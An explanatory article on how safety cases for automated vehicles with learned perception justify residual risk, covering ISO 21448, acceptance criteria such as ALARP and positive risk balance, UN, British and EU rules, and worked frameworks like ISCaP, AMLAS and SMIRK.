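# Residual risk and continuous improvement arguments in safety cases for learned perception systems

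## What is a safety case, and why does a learned perception system always leave some risk?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developer writes it, and an assessor independent of the development team judges whether it holds. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft rules called for this demonstration as a safety case, made of claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

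An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Much of the difficulty is in perception, which means working out from sensor data what is on the road. Developers train neural networks to do this, and a trained network always has some failures that nobody has found or removed. The risk that remains after all chosen safety measures is called the residual risk. Developers usually defend it by arguing both that it is acceptable and that they will monitor the system in service and improve it.

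### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that could be false. Evidence is any record relevant to the claim, such as test results, analyses or driving logs. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, start from one claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They then split it into a claim about operation inside the defined operating context and a claim about what happens outside it. A small argument of that shape, for a robotaxi and the pedestrians around it, might run like this:

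- Claim 1: The robotaxi is acceptably safe for pedestrians in the city centre, by day and night, at up to 35 mph.
- Argument: The car can seriously injure a pedestrian if it detects them too late, whether the developer knows the cause or not, or if it drives on in conditions outside its design. If claims 2, 3 and 4 all hold, injuries by any of these routes are rare enough.
- Claim 2: Late detections from causes the developer has identified are rare enough. Evidence: tests of each cause, such as low sun, umbrellas, and people stepping out from behind parked vans.
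- Claim 3: Late detections from causes nobody has identified are rare enough. Evidence: a large number of test miles on representative streets, with a count of the pedestrians the system missed.
- Claim 4: The car recognises when it is leaving its design conditions and comes to a safe stop. Evidence: track tests and driving logs.

An assessor can accept every test result under claim 2 and still doubt that the list of causes is complete. Hawkins and colleagues mark such places in the argument and require a separate justification for each, such as why the developer's search for hazardous scenarios was thorough enough. Claim 3 is harder to justify because, by definition, there is no list to check.

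ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles, defines several terms used in this argument (ISO, 2022). A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, such as driving on towards an occupied crossing. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. In claim 1, these are the city centre, day and night, at up to 35 mph. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. What counts as "rare enough" therefore depends on an acceptance criterion, which somebody has to set and defend.

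Developers of older cars didn't have to justify the remaining risk as explicitly. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that a person can overrule a driver assistance system, so a human driver's abilities serve as the reference for accepted risk. Without a driver, that reference is gone, and the developer has to state how much risk is left and why it is tolerable.

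### Why a learned detector resists ordinary assurance

Many times a second, a perception system takes in camera images, and often lidar and radar returns, and outputs a list of objects. Each object typically has a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist"), a position, a size and a speed. The software that plans the car's path works from that list. If a pedestrian is standing in the road and the list has no entry for them, the planner will not brake for them.

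In ordinary safety engineering, engineers start by writing a complete specification of what a component must do. They then break it into smaller requirements and verify that each one is met. This is laborious but possible for a brake controller. For perception, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules only partly capture such a category, so people rely on examples. A child on a scooter is presumably a pedestrian, and so is someone in a wheelchair or a mascot costume, but no finite set of rules settles all such cases in advance.

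The training images cannot replace a specification, which must cover every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, and not just the images in the training set. Developers can still write partial requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that every box the network draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. An engineer can test this requirement, but it specifies only how tight the box should be and doesn't define what counts as a person, which is where the dangerous errors are. The same guidance uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what developers implicitly want from the outputs and what they manage to write down.

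Because the network learns its behaviour from data, reviewers also have no specific code to inspect for cases such as people carrying ladders. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) concludes from this that the limits within which a learned model works are hard to determine, which rules out formal guarantees, and that nobody can validate the model over the complete ODD because the input has too many dimensions. A single colour image from a two-megapixel camera holds six million numbers, so testers can only sample the possible inputs.

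A good average can hide the problem, because errors tend to cluster in unusual conditions. In an invented example, a detector encounters a million pedestrians, 99% of them in ordinary conditions, where it misses one in 100,000. The other 1% are out in heavy rain at night, where it misses one in 100. It will miss about 10 people in ordinary conditions and 100 in the rain. The overall rate, roughly one in 9,100, describes neither situation, and testing mostly on dry days would produce a much lower one. Rain also lengthens the stopping distance, so a miss is more dangerous in the same weather that makes it more likely. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence before they argue that a situation is low-risk because it is rare.

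All of these cases can occur without anything being broken. The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. A camera can work perfectly, and the software can run as its programmers wrote it, while the network still fails to detect a person in a dark coat. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system with a learned component, likewise notes that a system that meets the functional safety standard can still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings inadequately.

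### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO uses the term functional insufficiency for a limit of the design or the trained model that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. One kind, an insufficiency of specification, is a gap in the requirements, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. The other, a performance insufficiency, is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy.

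A functional insufficiency has no effect until some circumstance in the world, called the triggering condition, activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) traces the chain of causes for a network that fails to recognise a sign because it generalises badly to images unlike its training data. The wrong output is an output insufficiency, which means that a component without a fault delivers a bad result. This leads to hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle, because the car does not stop. A similar chain might start with a man carrying a mattress across the road. If the training data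 contained few such images, the network may leave him out of the object list. The car then keeps its speed, and he is harmed if he cannot get out of the way.

The chain can break at several points. A radar may still detect the man, in which case the camera network's weakness causes hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness elsewhere (ISO calls this a "multiple-point functional insufficiency"). The developer can collect more images and retrain, or restrict the ODD to exclude the triggering condition. Both remedies require someone to have already found the combination of weakness and trigger.

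*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that unknown influences from an open world leave residual risk in any automated driving system, whether or not it uses neural networks. Learning makes the problem worse because it removes the specification and readable code that would otherwise help engineers search for weaknesses.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, the situations a vehicle may meet, into four areas based on whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them.

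| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crossing in daylight, tested and handled | Area 4: an untried situation that the car would handle |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a pedestrian against low sun, whom tests show the system detects late | Area 3: an untried situation in which the car would miss the pedestrian |

The work is largely moving scenarios between areas. When testing reveals a new hazardous scenario, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a design change that removes the hazard moves it to area 1. Some scenarios may stay in area 2 if the developer can show that they are rare enough or the harm mild enough. These also contribute to the residual risk, but the developer can examine them one at a time. Residual risk arguments for learned perception are mostly about area 3, where the developer cannot do this.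 Reichenbächer and colleagues describe the standard's approach to area 3 as statistics-based testing, which requires enough representative exposure to argue that the remaining scenarios seldom cause harm.

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand situations that each arise once a century may matter less than one that arises every week, so a developer who has found and fixed 500 scenarios has not yet shown that this removed much risk. No one knows how many hazardous scenarios remain, either. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that the standard gives no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk.

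Later standards do not provide a checklist that closes this gap. ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk are not possible, because the applications are so varied and the field moves so fast. It calls for each project to make its own assurance argument. Much therefore depends on the quality of the reasoning and on the assessor who reads it.

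### A worked example: 1,000 robotaxis

The example throughout is an invented fleet, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A company runs 1,000 robotaxis in a city. Together they drive 50 million miles a year, or 50,000 per car. The company's target is at most one serious pedestrian injury from a missed detection per 100 million miles. A critical encounter is one with a pedestrian in which late detection could lead to serious injury. A critical miss is a critical encounter in which the detector does not report the pedestrian in time. Some critical misses end without injury because another sensor responds or the pedestrian steps back.

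The target concerns the average rate of harm that a system brings to society, not the risk in a single scene. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) call this macroscopic risk in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The target limits the long-run rate, not the count in any one year. A fleet running exactly at the limit would average one injury every two years.

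The number of injuries in a given year varies around that average. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a year with no injuries as e^(−λm), where λ is the true injury rate per mile and m is the number of miles driven that year. At the target rate of one injury per 100 million miles, the probability of no injuries in 50 million miles is 61%. At twice that rate it would still be 37%, and at four times the rate about 14%.

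These figures reflect two kinds of uncertainty, random variation and lack of knowledge. Random variation is the scatter that would remain even if the company knew λ exactly, so no amount of study would let it predict whether next year's count will be zero or one. A trained detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so this variation comes mainly from events on the streets, such as whether a man with a mattress crosses this year and whether a car is coming when he does. Lack of knowledge is the company's uncertainty about λ, which more driving and better analysis can reduce. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats assurance as reducing uncertainty about whether the system will behave acceptably safely, to a level people can accept. For area 3, that uncertainty is mostly lack of knowledge.

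Betschinske and colleagues list three conditions for the Poisson model: events must be independent, the expected number of events must grow in proportion to the miles driven, and two events must not happen at the same time. Events in a robotaxi fleet may not be independent, because all 1,000 cars run the same network and one night of freezing fog can expose the same weakness in every car at once.

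For this fleet, "what remains is acceptable" means that on the day of release λ is at or below one per 100 million miles, areas 2 and 3 included, and that the company has enough evidence to be confident of it. "We will watch the system and improve it" is a claim about the company as well as the car. It holds only if staff notice when a scenario from area 3 occurs on the road, trace it to its cause, and change the system without breaking something else. Regulators want both claims. The UN rules combine a demonstration of no unreasonable risk with continuous monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to UN News, and ISO 21448 requires developers to define their field monitoring process before release. Betschinske and colleagues note that one purpose of that monitoring is to check whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate.

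## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides?

In the robotaxi example, the limit of one serious pedestrian injury per 100 million miles is an acceptance criterion, the condition that residual risk must meet before release. Safety engineers have several established rules for setting such a criterion, most of them from older industries.

### The main criteria

| Criterion | Condition on the remaining risk |
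|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The risk is below an upper limit, and any further measure would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies |
| *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good" | The new system carries no more total risk than a comparable existing one |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds no significant amount to the death rate of the age group least likely to die |
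| Positive risk balance | The system causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No risk remains that society would find unacceptable in the context |

ALARP comes from British health and safety law. The developer lists the further measures it could take, estimates what each would cost and how much risk it would remove, and adopts every measure whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. The standard tightens as technology improves, because leaving out a better sensor is hard to justify once it is cheap. A developer cannot use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit.

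GAMAB, a principle from French railways, requires a new system to be overall at least as good as the existing one. A new signalling system can therefore handle one hazard worse than the old system did if it makes up for this elsewhere. Railway engineers usually have an old system to compare with, but many functions of learned components have no technical predecessor, so positive risk balance compares them with the human driver.

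Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) concerns the risk to an individual. The European railway standard EN 50126 starts from the death rate for children aged about 5 to 15, which it puts at two in 10,000 a year. It allows a single technical system to add a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. The limit for serious injuries is one per 10,000 people a year.

In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) recommend that the top claim of a safety case be the absence of unreasonable risk, which is ISO's definition of safety. They recommend it partly because it makes explicit that some risk remains. But the definition sets no threshold, so a developer who makes this claim still needs another criterion for deciding how much risk is unreasonable.

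### Positive risk balance and ALARP can disagree

Suppose human drivers on the robotaxis' streets seriously injure four pedestrians per 100 million miles. Suppose also that the robotaxis run exactly at their limit, seriously injure pedestrians only through missed detections, and cause as much other harm as human drivers do. Over the fleet's 50 million miles a year, human drivers would seriously injure two pedestrians on average and the robotaxis 0.5, so the fleet easily achieves a positive risk balance.

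An engineer then suggests slowing the cars near crossings in heavy rain. This would cost $50,000 a year in lost fares and prevent a fifth of the injuries, or 0.1 a year. If the company values preventing a serious injury at $1 million, the benefit is $100,000 a year, twice the cost. Under ALARP the company has to make the change, even though its cars already injure only a quarter as many pedestrians as human drivers do. The company could reasonably decline to put a thermal camera on every car, which would cost $4 million a year at $4,000 per car. If the cameras halved the injuries, they would prevent 0.25 a year, at a cost of $16 million per injury prevented.

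The two criteria can also conflict in the opposite way, because a company can satisfy ALARP with cars that are more dangerous than the drivers they replace. The best detector anyone can build at a bearable cost might still leave the fleet injuring six pedestrians per 100 million miles, which is more than human drivers injure. That rate satisfies ALARP if it is below the upper limit. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots that learn in open-ended ways, where the risk left after designers have taken every available measure may still be unacceptable to society.

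MEM would hardly constrain this fleet. In a city of 500,000 people, it would allow 50 serious injuries a year, 100 times the company's own limit. But that calculation averages over all residents, and a crossing guard who stands on a robotaxi route all day bears much more risk than most.

### Using criteria together

A fixed limit doesn't require a developer to reduce risk below it, and requiring only that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) may leave too much risk. A safety case for a learned component can therefore make two separate claims near the top of its argument. The first is that dangerous failures are rarer than a fixed rate, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the developer has met the ALARP requirement at every stage of the component's life.

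Suppose a warehouse robot uses a network to judge whether a person has waved it through. The fixed claim might be that the network detects a signal that nobody gave in at most one of N cases, with N derived from a comparison with human forklift operators. For the ALARP claim, there is little evidence on how much of any safety measure is enough. For example, no one knows what share of a network's artificial neurons a set of tests should activate. The developer can instead track the cost and benefit of each measure and define when to stop. The developer has to spend enough to meet the harder of the two claims. If meeting the fixed rate costs more than is reasonably practicable, the developer has to ask whether to build the product at all.

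HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, combines two principles in its risk framework: new automated driving technology should not expose road users to unreasonable risk, and it should support the goal of making road transport safe for everyone.

Loba and colleagues also separate criteria by scale. A global criterion limits the total harm from all driving, as the robotaxi company's limit does. A scenario-based criterion limits the risk in one kind of situation, such as a pedestrian crossing against low sun. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer estimates the risk, sets a tolerable level, and adds safety measures until the risk falls below it. For unknown scenarios, the developer needs enough confidence that they will not cause the system to violate any criterion. At both scales, the developer has to define the criterion, show that the system meets it, and ensure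 that the system continues to meet it in service.

A scenario-based criterion might reveal that a fleet with few injuries overall is still dangerous at one badly lit crossing. But a fleet can stay within the limit for every listed scenario and still injure too many people, because small risks add up or because the harm comes from an unlisted scenario. Loba and colleagues leave open how to connect overall risk with risk in individual scenarios, including how to divide a total risk budget. They add that the tolerable level of risk depends on what people will give up for safety, since slower cars injure fewer people but take longer to get anywhere.

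### Objections to positive risk balance

Positive risk balance is easy to explain, and regulators considered it early. Slides from 2020 on the website of SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, list a "neutral or positive risk balance" as a bracketed requirement. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the fullest case against relying on positive risk balance.

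Koopman objects that an average can hide risk shifted onto one group. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers seriously injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while automated cars injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries fall from 100 to 70, so the risk balance is positive, but injuries to pedestrians, who unlike the occupants did not choose to get into a car, rise by half. Risk may also shift among pedestrians, for example if the detector finds adults on foot well but people in wheelchairs poorly. The Scottish Law Commission gave "equity in the distribution of risk" its own heading when it reported on the choice of a British safety standard.

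He also objects that the criterion excuses individual acts that would be negligent in a human driver. If someone drives through a red light and hits a child, a court considers whether a careful driver would have done the same, and 30 years of safe driving is no defence. Under positive risk balance alone, an automated car could do this and remain acceptable as long as the fleet's total harm stayed low.

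How much risk is acceptable also depends on which human driver the system is compared with. According to the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. A system could beat the average and still drive worse than most sober, attentive people.

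Developers reply that they use aggregate and event-level measures together. Loba and colleagues say the published approach of Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, distinguishes between global and scenario-based criteria much as theirs does. An event-level measure might test whether the car would avoid a particular collision that a careful driver would avoid. Developers can also break down the totals by type of road user. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's figures that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

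Those figures are good evidence that Waymo has not shifted risk from car occupants to pedestrians as a whole, but they do not show whether some pedestrians, such as wheelchair users, fare worse than others. Similarly, event-level measures answer the negligence objection best for situations someone has already defined, such as red lights. They offer less protection against a detector's unknown failures, for which the developer relies more on aggregate results. Even where a scenario-based criterion allows a low rate of some failure, a court can still find the single act negligent.

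### The United Nations instruments

The UN rules of June 2026 consist of two instruments. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The other is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, through which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN documents and session reports.

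Neither the draft Global Technical Regulation nor the UN Regulation sets a numerical safety target. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found only qualitative performance requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Department for Transport quotes the UN Regulation as requiring, "as a general concept", that systems be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

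Manufacturers have to give "competent and careful driver" a measurable meaning. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept. It could compare the system with a reference driver, check a set of behaviours, or do both, and the guidance would not presume that any approach is better. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, contains two models of such a driver. Engineers can use them to judge whether a human could have prevented a given crash, but the regulators adopted them without validating them against what people do in real emergencies.

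The meaning of unreasonable risk is also open to interpretation. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering society SAE proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. The UN working party was still reviewing the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. So in practice, a manufacturer will propose and defend a criterion, and the approval authority will decide whether to accept the argument.

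The UN Regulation is not yet in force, and the earliest it can take effect is late January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect on national law, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it. According to Sidley, the United States almost certainly will not.

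American law defines motor vehicle safety in terms of "unreasonable risk". But manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, mostly decides what is unreasonable through investigations once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports (2026) told the agency that comparison with a careful human driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if no independent party assesses them.

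In a December 2024 survey by the same organisation, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict standards. Since what counts as unreasonable risk depends on society's moral concepts, such surveys are some evidence of where the threshold lies. They do not give a numerical threshold, but they suggest that many people would not accept a standard for automated vehicles just because ordinary cars meet it.

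### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the decision to the Secretary of State for Transport, who must have particular regard to a published Statement of Safety Principles. The Act gives the statement two aims: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them. The second aim resembles positive risk balance applied to the whole road network.

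The government published a draft statement for consultation in June 2026. It sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, and the Department for Transport gives several reasons for not adding a numerical target. British trials are too small to show statistically that a system meets such a target. Collision records from some police forces are unreliable, which weakens local comparisons. Collision statistics also arrive too late for the minister to use when first authorising a vehicle.

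The draft instead sets out ten principles of behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and responding to hazards proactively. Principle 6 includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which directly addresses the concern about shifted risk. The principles on conduct partly address the objection about negligent acts.

The department reasons that if vehicles demonstrate careful and competent behaviour, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This inference is weak for learned perception. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000, independently each time, has a 99% chance of detecting all 100 pedestrians in a test. Observing behaviour can reveal bad driving, but it shows little about rare perception failures. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*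 (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

Article 9(5) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. They must also eliminate or reduce the risks they identify as far as is technically feasible through design and development. This wording appears stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost, but the article gives no threshold for "acceptable".

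Article 9 does not apply directly to cars. The Act exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of its provisions but requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force. In its proposal for that law, the Commission moved the date to August 2028 at the latest.

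A separate 2022 EU regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime. An annex gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify other measures. At an average speed of 20 mph, the invented robotaxi fleet would operate for 2.5 million hours a year, so this criterion would allow one death every four years on average. The company would still have to set its own limit for serious injuries to pedestrians.

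## How does a limit on injuries become a requirement on the detector?

The robotaxi company's limit is one serious pedestrian injury per 100 million miles, but engineers who test a detector on recorded images count missed pedestrians rather than injuries. To turn the limit into a requirement on the detector, the company needs to know how often its cars encounter pedestrians they could injure and how often a miss leads to an injury.

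Suppose the cars have one critical encounter per 1,000 miles, which makes 100,000 over 100 million miles. Suppose also that other safeguards, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, prevent injury after 99% of critical misses. One critical miss in 100 then injures someone, so the company can allow 100 critical misses in 100,000 encounters, or 1 in 1,000. As a formula:

injuries per mile = critical encounters per mile × probability of a miss × probability of injury after a miss

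With the company's figures, this is 1/100,000,000 = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100. A fleet exactly at the allowance would have 50,000 critical encounters and 50 critical misses a year.

The company needs evidence for every factor. If critical encounters are twice as common as it assumed, the allowance falls to 1 in 2,000. Proving that a detector meets the allowance is a separate, statistical problem.

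### From a crash to a single frame

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) formalized this kind of reasoning as the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). They wrote it because published safety cases covered either the whole vehicle or the network alone and left out the argument connecting the two. One earlier template included sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it did not show how the second figure affects the first.

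ISCaP connects the two levels in five steps:

1. The developer sets an upper bound on the probability that perception errors cause a crash, assuming that every other part of the vehicle works as designed.
2. The developer divides this bound among the hazards found in the vehicle's hazard analysis. For each hazard, engineers define a *hazardous misperception pattern*, which consists of a driving scenario and the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. One share of the bound is set aside for crashes that fit no pattern.
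3. For each pattern, the developer multiplies how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often a crash follows. The robotaxi calculation above does this for one pattern.
4. The developer splits the error rate by conditions that impair perception without changing the driving task, such as glare, rain or crowding.
5. Because a detector processes one frame at a time, the developer converts the limit on sequences of errors into a limit on errors per frame, for each scenario and condition.

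The share set aside in step 2 is the hardest to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% uncovered. They note that this assumes crash data from human drivers also apply to automated cars. The assumption is doubtful for a learned detector, which may miss a pedestrian almost any driver would see, such as a man carrying a mattress.

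The case study covers one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car that its lidar detector fails to report. The car's tracking software drops an object only after nine consecutive missed frames. Simulation and a physical model showed that interrupting braking for about half a second, or five more frames, could then cause a crash. A dangerous sequence therefore needs at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

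On a public dataset of driving in a German city, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. Salay and colleagues added a margin for sampling error, assumed that misses in different frames are independent, and calculated that a dangerous sequence would occur in at most about one approach in 10,000. They also assumed one approach every 500 metres, so that bound would still allow a crash every 5,000 km. This figure is cautious because it treats every dangerous sequence as a crash and assumes there is a stopped car at every intersection.

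Nearly nine-tenths of the bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. The dataset contained only 67 suitable crowded frames, so the margin for sampling error raised the miss rate used in the bound from 4.5% to 11% for those scenes. The cheapest way to improve this safety case might therefore be to collect more crowded scenes, without changing the detector.

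### What the independence assumption does

The robotaxi allowance applies to whole encounters. Suppose the detector has ten frames in which to report a pedestrian in time, and one detection is enough. If misses in different frames are independent, a detector that misses the pedestrian in half of all frames would pass, because the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. If misses are fully correlated, so that the detector sees a given pedestrian in either all ten frames or none, it has to detect pedestrians in 99.9% of frames.

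Real detectors fall between these extremes. Suppose that 99% of pedestrians look ordinary and the detector misses them in 5% of frames, while 1% look unusual and it misses them in 90% of frames. The average miss rate is about 6%, and an engineer who treated every frame as independent at that rate would calculate less than one chance in a trillion of missing a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames. The true figure is about 3.5 in 1,000, more than three times the allowance, because each unusual pedestrian has a 35% chance of being missed in all ten frames.

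Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They consider it appropriate to treat misses as independent for typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They conclude that typical and unusual cars need different formulas. If one stopped car in 1,000 were invisible to their detector, dangerous sequences would be about ten times as common as their bound allows.

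It matters just as much whether the other safeguards fail in the same conditions as the detector. The robotaxi calculation assumed that the safeguards prevent injury after 99% of critical misses, but heavy rain can degrade camera and lidar together. If the safeguards prevented only half the injuries for this reason, 50 critical misses in 100 would injure someone instead of 1, and the risk would rise fiftyfold, to 25 serious pedestrian injuries a year across the fleet. To meet the limit, the company would then need a detector that misses at most 1 in 50,000 critical encounters.

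The company therefore has to measure how well the other safeguards work in the encounters that the detector misses. A lidar system that finds 99% of pedestrians adds little protection if the 1% it misses are the same people the camera network misses.

### The stages of AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Once a requirement exists, the developer has to carry it through training and testing. AMLAS, the University of York's process for building a safety case for a learned component, does this in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a stop-sign detector. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the same example for BSI, Britain's national standards body.

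| AMLAS stage | What the developer does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the component's role and surroundings, and gives it safety requirements | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into targets for the network's performance and robustness | Score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, across set levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs |
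| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Take about 52,000 German images, remove signs that Britain doesn't use, and add synthetic heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate networks, chooses one, and records the reasons | Choose the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Has independent staff test the network on data that the developers did not use | Find how much simulated fog the network tolerates before its score drops below 0.90 |
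| 6. Deployment | Shows that the requirements still hold in the vehicle | Check the 95% requirement in the integrated system |

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, has a similar lifecycle. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI system, chooses its technology and architecture, prepares the data, verifies and validates the system, and analyses its errors and their causes. The lifecycle continues into operation, with field data collection and, where necessary, retraining and renewed approval. Developers repeat these steps as they learn more. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the recommended inputs for deriving requirements include functional insufficiencies found during operation.

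But ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to other, vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 therefore starts from targets already derived from the vehicle's risk criterion. It finds that developers of Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, cannot take this derivation for granted.

The stop-sign example has a gap at the same point. Hawkins describes the derivation in words: engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, allow for the number of signs on the route, and work out how many frames of detection the car needs to stop comfortably. This gives a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The example does not state the acceptable number of misses, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is strict enough. A detector could also meet the requirement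 while missing one sign in 20 completely, if it detected the other 19 in every frame.

The translation in stage 2 loses more information. The accuracy measure in the example is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more real objects, gives fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more accurately. The single threshold of 0.90 replaces separate requirements on missed signs, false signs and position. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance. Both versions of the example require the developer to justify the threshold against the original requirements, and the safety case depends heavily on that justification.

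### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS from beginning to end and publishes the data, code and test reports. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a car with a human driver, and it runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is limited to driving on country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes at full power, unless a "safety cage" blocks the braking because the detected object differs too much from the training data.

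SMIRK's developers identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking when there is no pedestrian ("ghost braking"). They reasoned that the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but cannot counteract a sudden unnecessary stop, so they designed SMIRK not to intervene when a detection is uncertain. A robotaxi has no driver, so its developer could not make the same choice.

Engineers from outside the development team tested the network on 208,884 new images:

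| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
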